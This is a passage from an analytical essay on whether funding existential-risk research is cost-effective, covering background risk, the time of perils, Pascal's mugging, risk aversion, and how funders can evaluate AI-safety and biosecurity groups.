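10^12 × 0.01*b* ÷ (*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)) life-years

That would bring the cost down to $20,000. But the $250 billion would buy only one century of protection, so the first formula suits the proposal better.

The table applies the first formula to all three estimates. Its last column shows what Millett and Snyder-Beattie found when they discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so people born more than a few decades from now count for very little.

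| Source of the risk estimate | Extinctions expected per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk per century | Original model with 5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.13–$5 | $250–$10,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Virus research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–$1,600 | $62,500–$3.1 million | $330,000–$16 million |
| Pattern of wars and attacks | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–$50 | $36,000–$100,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

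Accounting for background risk makes every cost estimate 2,000 times higher, because it shortens the future from 10,000 centuries to five. Thorstad gives the survey's upper figure as $1,000 rather than $10,000 because he miscopied 0.0005 as 0.005. Most of the original estimates are below the roughly $100 that the best health charities spend to save a year of life, but none of the corrected estimates are.

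People who warn about existential risk usually argue that it is high, but if it is high in every century, surviving this one gains us less. Someone who expects a 20% risk per century should therefore value the same absolute reduction in this century's risk at a hundredth of what someone who expects 0.2% does. Ord had made much the same point in *The Precipice*.

But Ord doesn't think Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a mistake. They meant their million years as an average, and a small chance of a very long future can raise an average a lot. A 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself add 1.25 million years to that average. He says that if the risk does stay high, the benefit falls from "overwhelming" to "large".

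### Fewer people than the Earth could hold

The third objection is that Bostrom worked out how many people the Earth could support, but people may not choose to have that many children. The world average has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and it is below two in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

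If there will be 30 billion future people, Rees's one-in-a-million reduction is worth 30,000 lives. Wars and famines become more important relative to extinction, because they too can change how many people will ever live.

Assuming that fertility stays at 1.66 for centuries is bold, though perhaps no bolder than Bostrom's assumption of a steady population of one billion. Fertility might rise again, for example, if groups that have many children make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often don't copy their parents' family size. This is a reason to doubt a quick recovery, but it can hardly settle how many children people will have in the year 3000. And if there is even a 1% chance that humanity keeps a population of 10 billion for a million years, that adds a trillion expected lives, over thirty times the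 projected total. Ord therefore thinks that allowing for population collapse would hardly change the expected value.

### The time of perils

The usual reply to the first two objections is that we live in a "time of perils". On this view, which Carl Sagan popularized, new technology has made the risk high for now, but if humanity gets through the next few centuries, the risk will fall and stay low.

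In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing risk today astronomically valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so should do everything possible to survive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

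The next table uses his model, with 10 billion lives per century, to value Rees's absolute risk reduction of one in a million this century. The other rows come from the calculations above.

| Assumption about the future | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 8,200 |
| 30 billion more births, no other catastrophes | 30,000 |
| 20% risk in every century | 50,000 |
| 20% for fifty centuries, then 0.01% | 52,000 |
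| 20% for two centuries, then 1% | 810,000 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 80 million |
| Bostrom's billion safe years | 10 billion |

If the dangerous period is long, the value is almost the same as if the danger never ended. A short period raises the value much less if the risk afterwards settles at 1% rather than 0.01%.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough for the risk to fall this far, but Thorstad finds this too vague to justify such a steep drop. More international unity would help, because a world government would gain the whole benefit of safety, twenty times what a country with 5% of the world's population would gain. Even so, this may still not reduce the risk enough.

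Leopold Aschenbrenner used an economic model to make a more detailed case in 2020. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Something similar has happened with some kinds of pollution. Thorstad's main objection is that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which is doubtful because safety from global catastrophe is a public good.

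The best argument for the time of perils is probably that we face some dangers only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that the risk from creating superintelligent AI doesn't start afresh every century. Either such AI is impossible, or we survive its arrival, or we don't. It adds that a benign superintelligence might then protect us from other dangers, though it would have to do so permanently. This is a good reason to doubt that the risk stays at 20%, but a much weaker reason to expect a risk of 0.01% for ever, because later inventions may bring dangers of their own.

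### How small a chance is enough?

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to almost zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first. Together, these chances divide the value of preventing a catastrophe today by only 100, which makes no practical difference to a number like 10^52.

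Thorstad concedes that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils gives an astronomical value "on many assumptions". He doesn't expect any one objection to defeat longtermism, but he hopes that several together will cut such estimates by enough orders of magnitude to do so. He also complains that people make up small probabilities instead of giving reasons for them, and told Keys that assignments of probability are "statements in need of argument."

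Thorstad is right to ask for reasons, but his position is harder to defend if the numbers can be as large as Bentham's Bulldog suggests. Doubts about the future can outweigh 10^52 possible lives only if we are almost certain that no such future will happen, and nobody has good grounds for that certainty. The remaining way to resist the conclusion is to question whether we should multiply value by probability even when the probability is tiny. Ord suggested that this would have been a better criticism than Thorstad's, because so much of the expected value comes from a few extreme possibilities.

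### Pascal's mugging

The standard example is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and raises the offer until the reward, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

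An obvious reply is that bigger promises are less believable. If the chance that the mugger is honest falls as fast as the reward grows, raising the offer doesn't increase its expected value. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog says that rewards in real life often work like this, and sees no reason why astronomical ones should be different. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can't be sure the probability always falls this fast, and that a slight doubt is enough to make the expected value huge again.

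In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that any sure benefit, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently great benefit. Bradley Monton rejected it in 2019, arguing that a reasonable person may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He reasons that we each have one life, and someone who keeps accepting long shots will probably just lose. He thinks the threshold is partly up to the individual, and put his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

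Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities causes trouble when people divide a risk into small pieces. If a million small projects each reduced the risk by slightly less than the threshold, we would judge each one worthless, even though together they might do a lot of good. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore has to decide which actions to consider together, and there is no obvious way to do that.

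Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, mainly by showing what rejecting it would commit us to. Most people would give up the certainty of saving a thousand lives for a 99% chance of saving a million. They would presumably then accept a further 1% relative reduction in the probability if the number of lives rose enough, and so on. After 1,375 such trades, the probability is below one in a million, and the trades can continue. To avoid fanaticism, we have to refuse one of these trades, however much better the prize becomes, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

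Wilkinson's argument shows that the alternatives are strange too, but it doesn't make giving the mugger the wallet seem more sensible. There is no agreed solution, so a case for funding a research centre is more persuasive if it still works when we ignore probabilities like one in 2 quadrillion.

### Is one in a million that small?

Rees's figure is about 2 billion times Monton's threshold. Others have proposed much higher thresholds. The mathematician Émile Borel thought a chance of 1 in a million was negligible in an individual's everyday life, and in the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000.

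Most people act on tiny probabilities, despite Borel's advice. American roads have about one death for every 8 million ten-mile trips, yet people routinely fasten their seat belts for such a trip. People also vote, although the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that an average American voter had a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Voting is weaker evidence than seat belts because many people vote out of duty or habit, but few would call a voter the victim of a Pascal's mugging.

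Seat belts differ from research centres because there are billions of car journeys but only one twenty-first century. A safety rule that removes a one-in-a-million risk from each journey will almost certainly save thousands of people, whereas a donor who lowers the century's risk by one in a million will almost certainly not change whether a catastrophe happens.

Even so, one in a million is an ordinary probability compared with those in Pascal's mugging. The problem arises when it is multiplied by the chance of a vast future. Bostrom's reduction of 10^-20 is far below Monton's threshold, but his reduction of 10^-8 is well above it. If Rees's reduction matters only because of a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the galaxy, the combined probability is 10^-15, only about twice Monton's threshold. Someone who values the reduction for the 8,200 lives doesn't need the second probability.

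### What risk aversion does to the result

A donor can take every probability seriously and still dislike risk. Rethink Priorities modelled such donors in 2023, comparing $100 million spent on reducing existential risk with the same amount spent on malaria nets or animal welfare. The model counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years.

Twelve imaginary projects to reduce existential risk differed in how likely they were to have any effect, how likely that effect was to be good, and how large it was. The least effective had a 20% chance of doing anything and, if it did, a 45% chance of raising the risk. On average it reduced the risk by about 0.2 basis points per $1 billion. That is about two in a million for $100 million, twice Rees's standard.

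For a donor who maximises expected value, that project saves 13 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 19 for malaria nets. Projects that reduce existential risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion are at least ten times as good as the nets. The model's comparison with animal welfare depends heavily on how much the suffering of hens and shrimps counts. Under the organisation's own estimates, campaigns against cages for hens do better than nearly all plausible projects on existential risk.

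Rethink Priorities then assumed that donors dislike their money achieving nothing, and dislike doing harm even more. A slight aversion to these outcomes was enough to make every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects whose effect, if any, had a 90% chance of being good remained better than doing nothing under a small to moderate aversion, but most of the plausible ones were then no more than ten times as good as malaria nets.

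This attitude is understandable in a donor, but if a thousand donors each refuse a project that will probably achieve nothing, the world may lose a set of projects when it was almost certain that several would have worked. Rethink Priorities also tried a milder version, in which donors give themselves credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not it would have happened. Under that version, projects that were likely to have an effect, and a beneficial one, kept most of their value.

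### If only people alive now count

Most of these objections hardly affect a case built on the 8,200 lives. That case doesn't depend on humanity surviving for ten million centuries, on future birth rates, or on whether the time of perils ever ends. Background risk still matters, because people saved from one catastrophe may die in another. But even if other catastrophes had a 20% chance of killing everyone soon, the 8,200 would fall only to about 6,600.

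Fanaticism isn't much of a problem either, because at most 8.2 billion lives are at stake, and a mugger can't raise the offer by inventing more people. Reducing the risk by as little as Monton's threshold would save about four millionths of a life on average, which nobody would pay much for.

With discounting, huge stakes no longer guarantee that the spending is worthwhile. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's discounted figures, only the survey estimate brings the cost of a life-year below $100,000, which is roughly what rich countries will pay in healthcare. They calculated that the spending is worthwhile for people in the near term if the chance of extinction from biological causes is above 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century. Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics is above that threshold, but the estimates from virus research and past wars fall short of it by a factor of at least seventy.

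The possibility that a project will backfire is as serious a problem for this case as for Bostrom's. If a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only a tenth of what it would be if the project were certain to lower the risk, whether we count 8 billion lives or 10^52.

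## How can a funder tell whether a group lowers the risk or raises it?

A project that is almost as likely to backfire as to help is worth very little, so a funder needs some way to tell whether the group it pays for lowers the risk or raises it. It can't use a randomised trial, because there is only one world to observe. Doctors can give a medicine to a randomly chosen half of their patients and compare how many recover in each half. NunoSempere (the forum name of Nuño Sempere), whose review also set out the prices per basis point, rates ten ways of judging work on existential risk there and calls randomised trials "impossible".

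Even a trial wouldn't divide the credit between groups. Suppose a law passes only because one group drafted it and another won over the ministers. Each can truthfully claim the whole effect, because the law would have failed without it. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this double counting by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors might have joined. Here each group would get half the credit. But calculating Shapley values properly would require knowing what would have happened in even more alternative scenarios than a trial would. As a rough substitute, NunoSempere suggests reducing a group's credit in proportion to the number of people or steps the result needed.

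| Method | Can a funder use it? | Does NunoSempere recommend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | "Even more impossible" | No |
| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No |
| Direct estimates of the reduction in risk | With effort | Maybe |
| Comparisons of relative value | Yes | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs, such as papers and briefings | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds | Yes | Yes |
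| Copying other funders | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation |
| Scoring against a checklist | Yes | No |

A funder might use a natural experiment, comparing people a fellowship narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. CSER could do this with applicants to its master's degree and learn whether the course changed their careers, but not whether those careers made anyone safer. Most other work in the field has too few similar cases to compare.

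NunoSempere clearly recommends two methods, both modest. The first is to count intermediate outputs and adjust them for quality, although someone still has to decide how many papers are equal to one good briefing. Harmful outputs also raise the total, since a paper that helps a terrorist is counted like any other. The second is to set thresholds, which are easier to use because a funder only has to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the group is doing anything at all, whether it is absurdly expensive, and whether some other project is plainly better.

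Other funders' decisions may rest on little research, so copying them is risky. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the best known, spends only about an hour on each grant. If funders all defer to one another, a good project may get nothing because each assumes that the others know something bad about it. Checklists are also imperfect, because a group with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as useful. NunoSempere accepts some reliance on expert intuition, mainly because nobody has yet built a good enough replacement.

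### Comparing grants with each other

People may find it easier to say that one grant was three times as good as another than to say how much either lowered the risk. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers who knew the field to compare nine grants in two ways. They compared pairs of grants in an app. On a separate form, they compared each grant with a typical one of its kind, and the typical ones with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. They gave each answer as a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value.

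In many cases, the same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, the researchers mostly agreed with one another. Sempere took this as weak evidence that they were accurate, since they might have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. The method also had trouble with grants that some researchers thought were harmful, because the software averaged the answers in a way that didn't work with negative values.

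A later survey asked 50 people with experience in AI alignment to value different kinds of help. At the median, they valued one extra technical researcher as much as $125,000 for a good grantmaker, and they valued a typical AI journalist slightly more than a typical technical researcher. One critic thought the respondents badly undervalued government policy compared with their own community's work. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a ranking reflects knowledge or shared habits of thought.

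### A chain of guesses

An evaluator can estimate a reduction in risk directly by breaking the path from the group's work to its effect on the world into steps and multiplying the probabilities. In an invented example, a group's report has a 5% chance of changing a rule. The new rule would remove 1% of a hazard that has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Others helped, so the group gets 20% of the credit.

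0.05 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0000001

This is 1 in 10 million, a tenth of Rees's standard. If the hazard had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the answer would be 1 in 100,000, or ten times his standard, with the same report and the same readers. Real disagreements are nearly as large. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment by the same date.

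The size of the hazard matters a great deal when a funder is choosing between groups that work on different hazards, such as AI and volcanoes. It doesn't affect the choice between two groups that work on the same hazard, because it multiplies the estimates for both groups equally.

Sempere made an estimate of this kind for GovAI. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He then guessed that GovAI had raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. These numbers imply that GovAI lowered existential risk by 0.162%, but he calculated 0.081%, seemingly because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. He then replaced the numbers with ranges and reported 0.52%. The averages of those ranges multiply to only about 0.05%, so he probably misplaced a decimal point.

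Even 0.05% is 500 times Rees's standard. But the estimate depends mostly on the improvement in the chance of a good outcome, which Sempere put at 0.1 to 10 percentage points. His main evidence was that GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, had taken a senior post in strategy and governance at DeepMind. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show what DeepMind did differently as a result.

Mistakes are common in such work. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) reports two significant mistakes in his earlier review of 24 grants, and significant errors in at least three of the ten evaluations in another of his reviews.

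Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not take estimates like these literally, even when the estimates are unbiased. A very high figure is more likely to come from a bad guess than from an extraordinary project, so the donor should adjust it towards what such projects usually achieve. Suppose that similar projects typically lower the risk by 0.1 in a million, give or take a factor of ten, and that a calculation for a new project gives 10 in a million, give or take a factor of 100. Weighting the two figures by their reliability in the standard way gives about 0.25 in a million. This correction is useful, but nobody knows what projects of this kind usually achieve, so the figure for similar projects is also a guess.

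### Adding harm

A funder can estimate harm the same way. Suppose the hypothetical report also has a 1% chance of making the hazard 5% more likely, and the group gets 20% of the blame.

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0000001

The harm exactly cancels the benefit. Raising the hazard to 10% makes both a hundred times larger, so they still cancel. The size of the hazard therefore affects only how much the report matters. Whether the report does good or harm depends on other numbers, such as how likely it is to change a rule or to give somebody a bad idea.

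#### Warnings that give people ideas

The best-known example of an information hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation, wrote that it had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a programme to develop them.

Al-Qaeda's weapons programme had produced no usable weapon by the time American-led forces drove the group out of Afghanistan in 2001. Public concern about such weapons had also led the United States to start stockpiling medicines against a biological attack. It is hard to say whether the public warnings did more harm than good, but they could have been just as useful to officials with less emphasis on how easy the weapons were to make.

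A group that looks for new hazards can't avoid this problem. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria probably took only a small risk, because nobody could make them and the scientists were asking people not to try. Publishing a method for making an existing virus spread more easily is much more dangerous, because a reader could use it immediately, while developing a vaccine might take a year.

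#### False alarms

In 1976 American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic after a new strain killed a soldier in New Jersey. The government vaccinated about 45 million people, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The programme became a standard example of experts raising a false alarm.

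There is some evidence that false alarms lead to deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of the warnings had been false. But people hear tornado warnings often enough to learn from them, and they may not treat rare warnings the same way. The alarm over the asteroid 2024 YR4 doesn't seem to have damaged astronomers' reputations, perhaps because they gave a probability and said it would most likely fall to zero.

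A warning can also lead to the wrong response. When Open Philanthropy helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, it worried that drawing attention to AI might lead to premature regulation. Sempere read the centre's testimony to Congress and found it mostly careful, although he couldn't tell whether it had affected policy. By 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking for compulsory risk assessments, so the regulation that Open Philanthropy feared might now count as a success.

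#### Did warnings about AI help to create the AI companies?

The most serious charge against the field is that it may worsen the hazard its members worry about most. NunoSempere writes that the AI safety community may have done more harm than good. The rationalists, an online movement that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, played a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The success of those companies attracted imitators who cared less about safety.

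Campos and Schiff describe one of the clearest links. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became the company's first investor. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started.

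However, many of the technical advances came from people with no such connection. Researchers at the University of Toronto set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, and Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Google, Facebook and Baidu all had commercial reasons to invest. Powerful AI would almost certainly have come without the warnings, though perhaps somewhat later and from different companies. Those companies might have been less willing to let government testers examine their models before release.

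The warnings probably sped up AI development a little, and nobody knows whether the extra caution they produced outweighed that. That history is weaker evidence against funding such a group today, because AI's power is now widely known and one more warning is unlikely to inspire another DeepMind. Funders who are still worried can choose work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as studying how existing models work internally.

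Funders should also be careful about whom they ask. In the forum discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, one commenter admits that people who have spent a lot of time on AI safety, including the commenter, are probably biased towards thinking the work does good.

### Reviews of actual groups

A forum writer known as Larks made the most persistent attempt to compare the groups. Every December from 2016 to 2021, he reviewed the year's work on AI safety for donors. He read many papers, judged what each group had produced and compared that with its budget. He gave little credit for conferences and publicity, because outsiders can't easily judge them.

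In December 2016, four years after Cambridge announced CSER, Larks found no published research on its website and called this "somewhat disappointing", though he credited it with helping to win the Leverhulme Centre's grant. By 2021 he was calling one of its papers, on competition law and AI, excellent, but he thought many of its researchers were not really focused on the long-term future. In one review he singled out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for how much it produced on roughly a tenth of the budget of larger groups such as CSER.

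The method depended on groups being willing to share their work. The Future of Humanity Institute asked to be left out in 2017, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept much of its research secret. By 2021 Larks also had conflicts of interest that he could not fully disclose, and he told readers to assume that these conflicts might affect his view of any group. He wrote in one review that he had again failed to find a scientific way to choose between charities.

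He explained why he had stopped in a reply to *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023). The reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and he was never sure how many people they helped. Other commenters pointed out that most of the money comes from a few large funders, so a public evaluator would have few customers. People in the field also tend to be friends, which makes candid criticism awkward. Another commenter doubted that even visible progress was a good guide to a project's success, and thought numbers were mainly useful for clarifying one's intuitions.

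Sempere reviewed CSER in 2021 by skimming its researchers' past work. He classed about 5 of them as "aligned", 4 as uncertain and 14 as "unaligned or unproductive". Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective", and he printed their objection. The count measures how many researchers shared his priorities, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might well put different researchers in the last group.

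Sempere's review of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters is more informative because the group had published a model of its own value. The group was about 95% confident that extra money for its work would do more good than extra money for AI safety. When Sempere put his own assumptions into the same model, that confidence fell to about 50%, though he still thought the case for working on emergency food was fairly solid. The difference shows how much a group's faith in its own work can affect the result.

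Newer reviews have not settled these disagreements. *Where I am donating in 2024*, by an individual donor, ranks campaigns for laws to slow AI down above research on making AI safe, because the research may not succeed in time. Larks, by contrast, thought in 2016 that taking AI policy to the general public would probably do harm. The donor would also consider GovAI only with a lot more money, although it looked outstanding in Sempere's estimate. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, another survey of the field, says that, unlike Larks's reviews, it doesn't mainly aim to direct donations.

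### Forty-nine in a million for one career

A model posted on the effective altruism movement's forum in 2023 estimates the value of one more person in AI safety instead of judging particular groups. By its estimate, that person's career lowers existential risk by 49 in a million. Its author warned that the model was "extremely naive and simple".

The model assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that 100,000 would be ideal, and that a field of that size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Each new person achieves less than the one before. A formula that reproduces the result is

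reduction = 20 points × ln(*n*) / ln(100,000)

where *n* is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 350 people to 351 adds about 0.0049 percentage points, or 49 in a million. With 10,000 people already in the field, the same formula gives less than 2 in a million.

The formula also implies that the first 350 people had already lowered the risk by about ten percentage points. NunoSempere's guess for the whole AI safety community is between 0.01 and 2 points. If we scale the model down to match that guess, one more career would lower the risk by between about 0.05 and 10 in a million, which might or might not meet Rees's standard.

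The author tried two other versions. If the benefit grows in a straight line, each new person is worth 10 in a million. If a tenth of the people do nine-tenths of the good, the average is 286 in a million, but a typical person achieves 31 in a million. The author concluded that one career is worth more than one in a million in every version. But every version is based on the assumptions that the field lowers the risk by many percentage points and that nobody in it does any harm, so the similar results are not much evidence.

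Readers also objected that most research has little effect and that someone else might have done some of it anyway. They added that two people who agree on how much the work lowers the risk each year could still differ a hundredfold on the total if they disagree about how long the dangerous period will last. A commenter on a similar model, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, pointed out that one more person should achieve less than the average, since 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 people would have. The logarithm in the 2023 model at least allows for that.

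### Checks for a funder

- Before paying, write down which decision the group hopes to change and who will make it. Ask that person about it two years later.
- Repeat the estimate with the hazard ten times larger and ten times smaller. If this changes the decision, compare the group only with others that work on the same hazard.
- Put the most likely harm through the same steps as the benefit, with its own probability.
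- Ask everyone else involved in a past success how much of the credit they claim. If the shares add up to more than 100%, reduce them.
- Get an estimate from someone whose career doesn't depend on the field, before the evaluators have talked to each other.
- Ask the group for something it decided not to publish, and for a hazard it found to be smaller than people feared.
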